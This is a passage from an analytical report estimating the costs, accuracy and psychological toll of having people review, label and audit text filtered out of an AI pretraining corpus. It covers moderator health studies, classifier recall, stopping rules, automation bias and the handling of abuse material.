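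Other office work can be worse for wellbeing than moderation. Of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had previously worked in customer support, half said moderation had improved theirs. This may be because their employer offered moderators support designed for the job.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of surveillance or insecure contracts. In Kenya, moderators faced both disturbing content and poor working conditions. Toussaint Nothias, of New York University, summarises a lawsuit by the former moderator Daniel Motaung, who alleges irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and interference with a union. If he is right, it would be a mistake to attribute all of the illness among Sama's moderators to the content they saw.

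### Reading compared with watching

None of the surveys separates people who mainly read from people who mainly watch. The best direct evidence about text is testimony from the Kenyan workers who labelled passages for OpenAI. All four workers Perrigo interviewed for TIME said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage. Four interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show that text alone can cause lasting distress.

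Evidence from other occupations supports the same conclusion. Emergency dispatchers hear about violence without seeing it, and studies have linked their work to PTSD. Spence and DeMarco cite a review that found high rates of secondary trauma among lawyers with traumatised clients. But dispatchers and lawyers deal directly with victims and may feel responsible for what happens to them, whereas a corpus reviewer would read about strangers, often years after the event.

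A reader has to picture the scene, so the effect of text may vary more between people. In the international part of *I've Seen Enough*, people who often form mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms, but the American part found no significant link.

Hateful text was the most common kind of disturbing content in Spence and DeMarco's survey, and 77% of the moderators had seen it. It can harm reviewers without causing the symptoms that a PTSD questionnaire covers. For example, a reviewer who spends months reading that their own ethnic group is subhuman may become angry or withdrawn.

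Dangerous technical text, by contrast, is rarely upsetting. A virologist checking thousands of laboratory papers is more likely to be bored than traumatised. So the risk to reviewers depends on which kind of text the developer wants to remove.

### Exposure in the example corpus

Each reviewer would read about 23,400 documents a year. How many of these are harmful depends on the share of harmful documents in the pile:

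harmful documents per reviewer a year = 23,400 × share that is harmful

Under the working assumptions, 17,500 people reading the whole example corpus would each see about 23 harmful documents in a year. If people read only the 34.5 million documents that the blocklist flags, and these include all the harmful ones, the job takes about 1,500 people, who would each see about 280 harmful documents. Either way, reviewers would see about 410,000 harmful documents in total.

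Toxic pages are more common than 1 in 1,000, so the table also includes two cases that use the earlier estimate of 3%. In the last row, a hypothetical classifier flags every toxic page, and half the pages it flags are toxic.

| What people read | Share harmful | Reviewers needed for a year | Harmful documents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, working assumptions | 0.1% | 17,500 | 23 |
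| Blocklisted documents only | 1.2% | 1,500 | 280 |
| Whole corpus, 3% toxic | 3% | 17,500 | 700 |
| Pages flagged as toxic | 50% | 1,050 | 11,700 |

In the last case, a reviewer would read about 50 toxic pages every working day, which is much closer to a moderator's job. These counts also leave out harmless but upsetting pages, such as news reports of massacres and survivors' accounts of abuse, which a reviewer would have to read before deciding to keep them.

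Having three people judge each document would triple reviewers' total exposure to harmful material. Planting extra harmful documents to keep reviewers alert would also increase it. If 10% of the documents were harmful, each reviewer would read about 2,300 harmful ones a year instead of 23. A developer would have to weigh its reviewers' accuracy against their health, at least for disturbing material.

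It is hard to say whether it is worse to expose 17,500 people occasionally or 1,500 people often. Spence and DeMarco come closest to an estimate. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.49 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.68 points higher than those who saw it even less often. In how often they see such content, reviewers who meet 280 harmful documents a year resemble the daily group, and those who meet 23 resemble the weekly or monthly group.

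Suppose that exposure caused all of these differences and that every harmful document is distressing. Compared with people who rarely see such content, the added distress would be:

- Blocklisted documents only: 1,500 × 4.68 ≈ 7,000 points
- Whole corpus: 17,500 × (4.68 − 4.49) ≈ 3,300 points

Reading the whole corpus looks less harmful, but the result depends on a difference of 0.19 points between two small groups of moderators. If the true difference were 0.4 points, the totals would be equal. If it were 1 point, reading the whole corpus would do two and a half times as much harm. The survey is far too imprecise to distinguish between these possibilities. Even the 4.49 could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 8.4.

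Adding up points also treats a slight drop in mood for many people as equal to a serious illness for a few. Many people would reject that and prefer to spread the exposure widely enough that nobody becomes ill. Spreading it only works if there is a safe level of exposure, and no study has found one.

A dose-response estimate would show how much the risk rises with each additional document. The surveys can't provide one because they don't count documents or grade their severity. Spence's group asked moderators how often they saw distressing content, but a person who is already unwell may find more content distressing. *I've Seen Enough* counted hours of exposure instead and found no significant link with PTSD or depression. But most of its moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such content, so it could not measure the effect of a full day's exposure.

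The smaller group is still preferable for practical reasons. The $18 hourly price described earlier leaves about $3,000 per reviewer a year for extra support. That comes to $4.5 million for 1,500 people and more than $50 million for 17,500. The developer would also know in advance who would see disturbing text, and could warn and prepare them.

### Which protections work

Companies offer moderators many kinds of protection, but few have been through a controlled trial, and the results are mostly disappointing.

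Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites recent independent research that found this does not reduce harm. Savio and colleagues cite other studies in which moderators had fewer negative feelings, so the evidence is mixed. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for text, because a reviewer has to read the words to judge them.

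Software can soften text before reviewers read it. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested this with people moderating hateful comments. For some, software hid the target or toned down the wording, while a control group read the originals. The comments seemed less severe to those using the software, but they did not feel better or less tired than the control group. Rewriting would also be risky in a corpus review, since whether a page is toxic or a method is dangerous can depend on the exact wording.

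Some guides for journalists advise imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this advice with 202 online workers, who judged 32 images, most of them disturbing. About half of the workers were told to imagine the glass. The instruction did not reduce anxiety, low mood or intrusive thoughts. The task was short and few of the workers would have been professional moderators, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from long practice, but there is no evidence in favour of the advice either.

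Some well-meant measures may backfire. McDonough and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed moderators pleasant pictures, such as baby animals, during their breaks. Experienced moderators became more stressed. The researchers suspected that people worn out by others' suffering had little sympathy left.

The evidence on counselling comes from surveys, which can't establish cause. *Content moderator coping strategies* found no link between using wellbeing services and lower distress or trauma. Spence and DeMarco found that people who used such services had less secondary trauma, but not less general distress. If the most distressed people are the most likely to seek help, both surveys would underestimate the benefit.

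Privacy may matter as much as the counselling. About 31% of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey had at least some doubt that the service was confidential, and they were more distressed than the rest. An employer could address this by paying for counsellors who do not report to it.

Support from colleagues has the most consistent results. Both *Content moderator coping strategies* and the first survey by Spence's group linked it to lower distress. It costs little, though a developer would have to give reviewers time to talk. Reviewers who work alone at home through an online platform and are paid per task would not have that time or any colleagues to talk to.

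*I've Seen Enough* recommends limiting daily exposure, and Spence and DeMarco recommend breaks and switching between types of content. Neither study tested these measures. Switching would be easy in corpus review because most documents are harmless, and a reviewer could alternate between flagged and ordinary pages. This would spread the exposure among more people but would not reduce the total.

Employers can also try to hire people who are less likely to be harmed. TaskUs uses a psychological test for this, but the study by Savio and colleagues did not compare screened workers with unscreened ones. In *I've Seen Enough*, the best predictor of PTSD symptoms and depression three months later was how often people had thoughts like "I am a failure". Such thoughts are also a symptom of depression, so the questionnaire may simply have identified people who were already unwell. Rejecting them would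 protect them from the work, but it would also deny them a job because of their mental health.

A simpler rule is to advertise the job honestly. According to the news site Zeale, one Kenyan lawsuit alleges that job advertisements did not mention violence or child sexual abuse, and that workers moved to Nairobi from other countries without knowing what the job involved. A developer hiring corpus reviewers could describe the worst material to applicants before they accept.

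### Compensation

In the best-known settlement, Facebook, now Meta, agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators who had developed PTSD and other conditions at work. That is about a sixth of the $330 million it would cost to have people read the example corpus once at the Sama price. Divided among 17,500 reviewers, it would be about $3,000 each. A settlement of this size would be a significant cost for a developer but would not by itself make exhaustive review unaffordable.

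Spence and DeMarco mention a ruling by a Spanish court that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work.

The Kenyan cases have moved slowly. Settlement talks between Meta, Sama and the former workers broke down in late 2023, according to Zeale. In September 2024, Meta lost an appeal, which allowed 185 former moderators to take their case over a mass dismissal to trial, according to a timeline by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The court was due to rule in two of the cases in February 2026 but postponed the ruling, according to the Centre's *Kenya* (2026).

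In April, Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators over alleged violations of their labour rights, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The legal fight continued, and in November Ngugi described it as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. This matters more now that the contractor, Sama, is closing down, because workers may not be able to collect much from a company in liquidation.

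Muthoni reports that the lawsuit 30 former moderators filed in August covers both moderation and work on training Meta's AI with footage from its smart glasses. They are asking for nearly $1 million each. If 1% of 17,500 corpus reviewers won that much, the developer would owe about $175 million. Claimants often receive far less than they ask for, but any estimate of the cost of human review should include this risk.

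### Harm to people who train the filters

Critics of automation can object that it only moves the harm to the people who label examples for the classifier. This is partly right, since the workers who described lasting distress to Perrigo were labelling text for an automated detector. Automation also creates new jobs that expose people to harmful material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes red-teamers, who have to repeatedly provoke AI models into producing harmful output and document how harmful it is.

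But a classifier needs far fewer labelled documents than a corpus contains. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184. If people had read each of these once, the work would have taken about 12,700 hours, or eight and a half reviewer-years. If half the documents were harmful, they would have read about 99,000 harmful ones, a quarter as many as in the example corpus. The developer could also reuse the classifier on its next corpus, while another exhaustive review would expose reviewers to harmful documents again.

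The objection is stronger for individual workers. If nine people did all the labelling, each would read about 11,000 harmful documents, hundreds of times as many as a person helping to review the whole corpus would read in a year. Dividing the work among 100 part-time labellers would cut this to about 1,000 each. Language models could label the clearest examples, so people read only the doubtful ones. With so few workers, a developer could afford generous pay, short shifts and independent counselling for all of them, and could check whether they stay well after they leave.

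## Having people check only what a classifier flags

In second-stage review, software screens every document and people check only the ones it flags. For the example corpus, this cuts the workforce from 17,500 people to about 1,500 for a year's work, though each reviewer sees more harmful text. Reviewers can restore harmless documents that the software flagged by mistake, but they can't catch harmful documents that it never flagged.

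### How the process works

A full version has four steps:

1. A classifier scores every document in the corpus.
2. The developer sets two thresholds. Software removes documents that score above the upper one and keeps those that score below the lower one.
3. People read the documents in between, known as the uncertain band, and decide which to keep.
4. The developer adds their decisions to the classifier's training data, and the retrained classifier scores the corpus again.

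OpenAI used a similar process in 2022 to remove violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, its image generator. The company first trained a classifier on a few hundred examples of each category. People then labelled images it had flagged. OpenAI set the threshold to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, so most of the images its labellers saw were harmless.

Their labels taught the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but OpenAI notes that they did not help it find the images it was missing. The fourth step has the same weakness in a text corpus. If reviewers see only flagged documents, they cannot correct the classifier when it wrongly passes a document.

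### The limit on recall

A harmful document is removed only if the software flags it and the reviewer agrees:

overall recall = recall of the first stage × recall of the reviewers

The blocklist built by O'Brien and colleagues has a recall of 98%. If the reviewers' recall is 95%, overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Even perfect reviewers could not raise it above 98%.

The blocklist flags 8.42% of the example corpus, or 34.5 million documents. One reading of these takes about 2.2 million hours, or 1,500 reviewer-years, and costs $28 million at the Sama price of $12.50 an hour. Under the working assumptions, about 402,000 of the flagged documents are harmful and 34.1 million are harmless. The table compares three ways to deal with them, using reviewers who have 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate:

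| Treatment of flagged documents | Harmful documents left in | Harmless documents removed | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them all unread | 8,200 | 34.1 million | None |
| One reviewer decides | 28,300 | 1.7 million | $28 million |
| Keep a document only if two reviewers clear it | 9,200 | 3.3 million | $54 million |

Adding one reviewer more than triples the number of harmful documents left in the corpus, because the reviewer can overrule the classifier when the classifier is right. Requiring two reviewers to agree before overruling it avoids most of that increase, provided their mistakes are independent. A single reviewer with the 77% recall of the weaker legal team described earlier would leave about 101,000 harmful documents.

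Second-stage review still compares well with having the same people read everything. Reading everything once would leave 20,500 harmful documents instead of the 28,300 above, but it would take 12 times as much work and wrongly remove 12 times as many harmless documents.

### Making the queue shorter

O'Brien and colleagues' second-stage classifier could reduce the number of documents people have to check. When they raised its threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the whole pipeline removed only 0.94% of the example corpus. A developer could remove those documents automatically as clear cases and have people check the rest of the flagged documents.

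The developer could also keep documents that score 0.0105 or less without review. The share of the example corpus between the two thresholds isn't available, but in the smaller body of text used at the end of training it was about 2.9%. The last row assumes the same share for the example corpus:

| What people read | Documents | Reviewer-years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the blocklist flags | 34.5 million | 1,470 |
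| Flagged documents that score 0.5 or less | 30.7 million | 1,310 |
| Flagged documents that score between 0.0105 and 0.5 | About 12 million | About 510 |

Removing high-scoring documents without review loses only some harmless text and can't add any misses. Any added misses come from keeping low-scoring documents without review. If 1% of the 402,000 harmful documents score below the lower threshold, about 4,000 more stay in the corpus.

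Research on hate speech gives a better idea of how quickly misses grow as the queue gets shorter. *NaijaHate* (2024) tested classifiers on Nigerian tweets, of which about 0.16% were hateful, close to the 0.1% assumed here. Its researchers calculated how much hate people would see if they read only the highest-scoring tweets. Applied to the example corpus, with reviewers who make no mistakes, the results would be:

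| Share that people read | Reviewer-years | Recall | Harmful documents left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 175 | 60% | 164,000 |
| Top 10% | 1,750 | 76% | 98,000 |

The test sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so these recall figures are uncertain. Other languages gave similar or worse results. In *HateDay* (2024), reading the highest-scoring 1% of tweets caught 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages, and catching more than 80% required reading at least 10%. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%.

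The blocklist did far better, with 98% recall while flagging 8.42% of the corpus. Dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, which hate speech often lacks. But the researchers measured recall mainly on scientific papers like the ones they took the terms from, so it may be lower for lecture notes or forum posts.

When reviewers can check only a few posts, platforms can prevent more harm by putting popular posts first, as Tonneau and colleagues did in their simulation, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Documents in a training corpus have no audience, but some appear more often than others. The corpus used for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, repeats some documents two to seven times. Reviewers could start with the documents repeated most often.

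### What a classifier's flags contain

The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* and counted scores of 3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 5, as harmful. It flagged 4.7% of the data. Reading the same share of the example corpus would take about 820 reviewer-years.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the rechecking, not people. It confirmed only 2.7% of the top-scoring documents as severe and rated 61% as benign. The false alarms also included spam written to attract search engines and pages full of words associated with piracy.

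The lower scores were also usually too high. The model downgraded 85% of the documents with a score of 3 and 98% of those with a score of 4. Of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4, it raised only three to severe.

Claude may have been too lenient in the audit, and people might have confirmed more of the flags. The researchers sampled only flagged documents, so the audit gives no information about harmful documents that scored below 3. Low precision did little damage in their main experiment because they added short moral reflections to flagged documents instead of removing them.

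Flags can be much more reliable than this. According to OpenAI, reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags on images that early DALL·E 2 users downloaded or shared. But the software had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those images, so it was a much narrower filter.

Most of the false alarms in the audit are easy to recognise, so software could clear them before people see them. A developer could write a simple rule for domain registration records, or have a second model recheck every flagged document. At the low price used earlier, a language model could read all 34.5 million blocklisted documents for about $6,300. People would then read only the documents it didn't clear. But if the second model clears a harmful document, no reviewer will see it unless the developer also has people check some of the cleared documents.

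### When harmless text is worth rescuing

Second-stage review mainly helps by returning harmless text to the corpus, so it is worth paying for only if the model needs that text. One reviewer per document would restore about 32.4 million documents, at about 85 cents each. If only one restored document in 100 teaches the model something it could not learn elsewhere, each useful document costs about $85.

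O'Brien and colleagues' side experiments suggest that the benefit may be small. They compared models trained on the example corpus without any blocklisted documents with models that also had the documents their classifier had cleared. The researchers did this twice, with different text at the end of training. The scores below are average percentages on four general tests and on two versions of the weapons-related biology test:

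| Text at the end of training | Blocklisted documents in the example corpus | General tests | Biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocklisted documents removed | All removed | 55.5 | 29.9 |
| All blocklisted documents removed | Cleared ones kept | 56.2 | 31.0 |
| Cleared ones kept | All removed | 57.9 | 30.4 |
| Cleared ones kept | Cleared ones kept | 57.4 | 30.5 |

Rescuing documents from the example corpus raised the general score by 0.7 points in one comparison and lowered it by 0.5 in the other. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The biology score rose slightly both times, though a safety filter is meant to lower it. Human reviewers might choose better than the classifier did, but there seems to be little general ability left for them to recover.

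However, general tests could miss a loss in a specialised field. A developer building a model for medical research may badly want the ordinary virology papers that the blocklist removed. Rescuing documents is also more valuable in a language with little text, or when the filter targets toxicity and removing too much makes the model harder to control.

Removing too much data can also distort what is left. OpenAI's image filters removed about 5% of DALL·E 2's training data, most of which did not break the company's rules. The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. An earlier model trained on filtered data showed almost only men when asked for "a ceo".

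OpenAI corrected most of this without having people restore removed images. It gave more weight in training to the kinds of images the filter had made rarer, which brought the two reductions to 1% and −1%. The company still preferred to remove too much, because it thought teaching a model something later was easier than making it forget.

A developer that does want the harmless text back could start with a quick review, in which reviewers restore only documents that were obviously removed by mistake and leave everything else out of the corpus. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' full pipeline removed a document about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, which a person could clear in seconds. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 34.5 million documents would take about 190 reviewer-years and cost $3.6 million.

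### Choosing which documents people see

Reviewers' decisions can also improve the classifier, so it matters which documents they read. In active learning, the classifier's current scores determine which documents people label next. One method, uncertainty sampling, picks documents near the decision boundary, where the classifier is least sure. Another, relevance feedback, picks the ones with the highest scores.

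In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) tested both methods from legal review on two sets of labelled online comments. Each test began with one harmful comment and one harmless one. They trained a simple classifier, used it to choose the next 100 or 200 comments, looked up their labels and trained it again. They then counted how many comments people would have to read in total to find 80% of the harmful ones.

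In the larger set, the 115,737 Wikipedia comments described earlier, reviewers reading in random order would have to read about 92,600 comments. A classifier trained on about 8,000 random comments cut this to 47,100. Choosing the training comments by uncertainty sampling instead cut it to 21,100, 55% fewer than with random training. In the other set, from the website ASKfm, the reduction was 28%.

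Active learning did not help at first. With only about 200 labelled comments, choosing by score was sometimes worse than choosing at random, because the classifier was still poor. In one rare category, further training took more work than it saved after about 4,500 comments. The results are somewhat optimistic, since Yang and colleagues assumed that every label was correct and that the team knew exactly when it had reached 80%.

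Legal reviews can have one phase or two. In a one-phase review, the team keeps reading documents and retraining the classifier until the end. In a two-phase review, the team trains the classifier first and then works through its ranked list. Lawyers favour two phases when the training labels have to come from more expensive people. A developer could likewise have virologists label a few thousand papers to train the classifier, then give the ranked list to ordinary reviewers.

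The uncertain band contains the most difficult documents. Ferrao and colleagues found only moderate agreement on prompts from such a band. Their classifiers had given each prompt a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful, and 70% of the prompts had been written to deceive a safety system. A developer should therefore expect more errors and disagreement in this band than in a test on ordinary documents.

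Neither method is good at finding a kind of harm that the classifier has never seen, because such documents may get confidently low scores. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem in its image collection. It trained hundreds of versions of its classifier to identify harmful images that they tended to miss, then searched the whole collection for similar images and had people label the results. This finds misses that resemble known examples, but to discover an entirely new type of harm, people would have to read some documents that the classifier did not choose.

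### When to stop reading

A review team finds fewer harmful documents as it works down a ranked list, and eventually has to stop. Most rules from legal review set a target recall, such as 70%, and end the review once the team has probably reached it, according to *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026). In the example corpus, a 70% target would leave 123,000 harmful documents and a 95% target would leave 20,500. In *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, Bin-Hezam (2025) trained a single model that can apply different targets and balance recall against reviewing effort.

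*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) objects that some stopping rules guarantee a level of recall but ignore its cost. By the *NaijaHate* figures, people reading the top 1% of the example corpus would read about 17 documents for each harmful one they found, at a cost of about $13. In the next 9%, they would read about 560, at a cost of about $450. Reading documents at random would take 1,000, so the ranking helps little there. A developer willing to pay $100 for each harmful document removed should stop somewhere between those two points.

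*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* proposes stopping when the evidence is good enough for the decision it has to support, even if relevant documents remain. Reviewers of a pretraining corpus could do something similar by training small models as the review progresses and stopping when removing more documents no longer reduces how much the models learn about the subject. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a large model might learn more from the same text than a small one does.

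### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own, and in the studies that did find bias, such experts showed much less of it. A virologist checking virology papers should therefore be less likely to defer to the classifier than a moderator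 with a quota.

A reviewer who always accepts the classifier's flag adds cost without improving on the classifier's decisions. If reviewers accepted the flag without thinking for a fifth of the harmless documents flagged, 6.8 million harmless documents would be left out of the corpus. Losing them would be wasteful but wouldn't make the model more dangerous.

Reviewers may develop the opposite and worse habit of clearing documents automatically. Only about 1 document in 86 in the blocklist's queue is harmful, so they will soon learn that the flag is usually wrong. In the visual search experiment described earlier, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of pictures contained one. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful documents in the queue, about 129,000 harmful documents would stay in the example corpus, including the 8,200 that the blocklist missed.

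The mix of documents in a queue can affect reviewers even if they never see the classifier's output. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), 226 people sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some had a balanced set, and others had one skewed towards one type. The researchers concluded that skewed sets lead people to make mistakes.

A developer could reduce both habits by hiding the classifier's score and making "keep" and "remove" equally easy to choose. It could also mix some unflagged documents into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. Reviewers would then have less reason to prejudge a document, and they might catch some of what the classifier missed.

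### Material that reviewers may not view

Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because ordinary reviewers may not be legally allowed to look at what the software flags. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) investigated it for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

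Most American institutions, including Thiel's team, can't lawfully view such images to check them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The team instead used PhotoDNA, which compares image hashes with those of known abuse images, so nobody on the team had to see the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that works with such material, helped verify the results.

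SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the investigation found more than 1,000 abuse images after checking only part of the dataset. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took its datasets offline, according to Fortune (2023). That did not affect existing copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it.

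The index has about 5.8 billion images, so 1,000 is about 1 in 6 million. The true share is higher, but even people who were allowed to look would have to view an enormous number of images to find one. Matching is much better suited to finding images this rare, but it can't find new ones. If a classifier flags a new image, somebody with legal authority has to confirm it.

A developer therefore shouldn't send this queue to ordinary reviewers or a contractor. It is safer to remove all matches and suspected images without anyone viewing them, and to report them to the authorities where the law requires it. Losing some harmless images matters little by comparison.

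Text is harder to match than images, because someone can reword a passage until it no longer resembles the known version. Laws on written material also differ more between countries than laws on images. A developer would need legal advice before letting anyone read text flagged as sexual content about children, even if the corpus contained no images.

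## Using people to label for and audit automated filters

People can influence far more of a corpus by labelling examples for a filter than by removing documents themselves. Reading 5,000 average documents takes 320 hours, which costs $4,000 at the Sama price or $32,000 with specialists. A classifier trained or chosen with those labels can screen hundreds of millions of documents. People can also read an audit sample to estimate how much harmful text remains in the filtered corpus. Both uses are cheap, but labels help only with the kinds of harm that labellers can recognise, and an affordable sample will usually miss very rare documents.

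### Where the labels come from

O'Brien and colleagues started with existing expert work. The creators of the WMDP test had collected the 24,453 proxy papers, along with 66,360 papers on general biology. The example corpus has about 16,800 documents for each proxy paper.

These are all scientific papers, while a web corpus also contains news, lecture notes and forum posts. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the proxy papers, and some of the general ones, as articles, lectures and exams. They also had Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. Their classifier's training set had this mix:

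| Source | Proxy for dangerous knowledge | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMDP documents | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Rewritten copies | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 198,184 |

Less than a quarter of the dangerous examples came directly from the experts' choices, and the model Llama supplied all the labels for web documents. Llama was instructed to count borderline text as dangerous, and it labeled about 11% of these documents dangerous. If these documents were typical of what the blocklist flags, about 1% of the example corpus contains proxy knowledge. That is ten times the working assumption, but much of this text would be ordinary virology that a developer might not call harmful.

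In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford took all their labels from models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. One Claude model described each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

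They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. A token next to a medical one needed to activate only one feature. The researchers used human judgement mainly to set these rules, which they did largely by inspecting the results. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to label whole documents.

Their best token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, and their document classifier scored 0.94. Both scores measure agreement with model-generated labels, so they don't show how often a doctor would agree with the classifiers.

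In another experiment, they gave every token the label of the sentence or document around it, then trained a token classifier on these rough labels. The resulting filter was only slightly worse. People labelling for a token filter may therefore be able to give one verdict per document instead of marking passages.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a stronger classifier on text labelled by a weak one. The stronger token classifier was more accurate than the weak one, but the stronger document classifier was less accurate. A developer filtering whole documents therefore shouldn't expect a powerful classifier to correct its labellers' mistakes. Human mistakes may follow different patterns from a weak classifier's, so this needs testing with human labellers.

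Rathi and Radford also point out that their labels identify text about a subject, while a developer wants to remove the text that gives a model an ability. Some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. They add that their labelling models were far more capable than the models they trained. A developer training a frontier model may have no stronger model to label its data, which makes human experts more valuable.

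### Tests that are too easy

A filter can score well on a labelled test set and still miss a lot of harmful text in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on a set of WMDP documents and their rewritten copies, and on a second set that added web documents. Recall was 98.0% on the first and 98.2% on the second, which seems to show that the blocklist also works on web text.

But the added web documents all came from those the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The first set had 9,782 dangerous documents, and the blocklist missed about 194. Adding 1,027 dangerous web documents without adding any misses gives:

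1 − 194 ÷ (9,782 + 1,027) ≈ 98.2%

The higher recall therefore results entirely from how the researchers built the test. The results on the rewritten papers are also inconclusive, because the researchers told the model to keep all technical terminology in the articles and lectures. Most blocklisted terms would therefore survive, but a web page that explained the same technique in everyday language could still get past the blocklist.

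O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would be too difficult. They infer from the filtered models' low WMDP scores that recall was high enough. The scores are good evidence that the filter removed a lot of relevant knowledge, but the proxy papers include some that the WMDP creators used to write the questions. A filter built from these papers may be better at removing answers to the test than at removing other dangerous biology.

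The synthetic documents that Chen and colleagues used in place of labelled ones also made a poor test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from a general exam, and a version of it trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best classifier on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small trained model, but the real filter worked better with the small model alone.

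The test may have been too easy because all its documents were answers to exam questions. A classifier could do well by recognising the topic of each question, without learning to find a dangerous paragraph in a long patent or a badly scanned report. Testing the classifier on even a few hundred real documents labelled by specialists might have revealed the problem before the researchers trained a model on the filtered text.

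People read samples of what Chen and colleagues' classifier flagged and found that the samples matched the intended target. Reading 1,000 random flagged documents takes only 64 hours and estimates precision to within about 3 percentage points, but it provides no information about recall.

Reading a small sample of removed documents can show where a filter discards harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few random documents that their filter had removed from the text used at the end of training. These included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. Most of the removed documents they examined from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, seemed to be false positives. A developer could use a more lenient threshold for that source.

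### Choosing a classifier with 800 labels

The developers of Apertus, an openly documented Swiss language model, used human labels to choose between classifiers. They wanted to separate ideologically controversial prompts from factual or technical ones so that they could train the model differently on each. According to the technical report *Apertus* (2025), volunteers from two Swiss universities provided 800 labels. The developers tested several models and sets of instructions against these labels, and the final classifier was 73% accurate.

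Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the volunteers' job was to evaluate and calibrate classifiers. The chosen classifier, based on the language model Qwen3-32B, labeled all the data. The project ended up with about 453,000 prompts, including some controversial ones added from other collections.

Some of the classifier's apparent errors are probably matters of opinion. Its accuracy was 73%, but two volunteers agreed with each other on only 66% of prompts, and the volunteers who judged a prompt were unanimous on 52% of prompts.

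With 800 labels, the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a poor classifier, but not to choose confidently between two that differ by one point. If the developers used the same labels to choose the classifier and report its accuracy, the reported figure is probably slightly too high.

This method would be much harder to use for rare dangerous text. Under the working assumptions, 800 random corpus documents would contain 0.8 harmful ones on average. The developer would so have to add known harmful documents to the test, and would need a separate way to check whether the filter misses other kinds of harmful text.

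### What a clean sample proves

To estimate recall on the real corpus, people have to read documents that the filter kept. Suppose a share p of these documents is harmful. The chance that n random documents include no harmful one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

When p equals 3/n, this chance is about 5%. So if people read n random documents and correctly find none of them harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3/n. For a corpus the size of the example corpus, this gives:

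| Documents read, none harmful | Limit on harmful share | Harmful documents that could remain | Reviewer-years | Cost at Sama price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 410,000 | 0.13 | $2,400 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 41,000 | 1.3 | $24,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4,100 | 13 | $240,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 410 | 130 | $2.4 million |

Finding no harmful documents in a filtered sample of 3,000 would barely show that the filter had done anything, because the working assumption is that 1 in 1,000 documents was harmful before filtering. Lowering the upper limit on the remaining harmful rate tenfold takes ten times as much reading.

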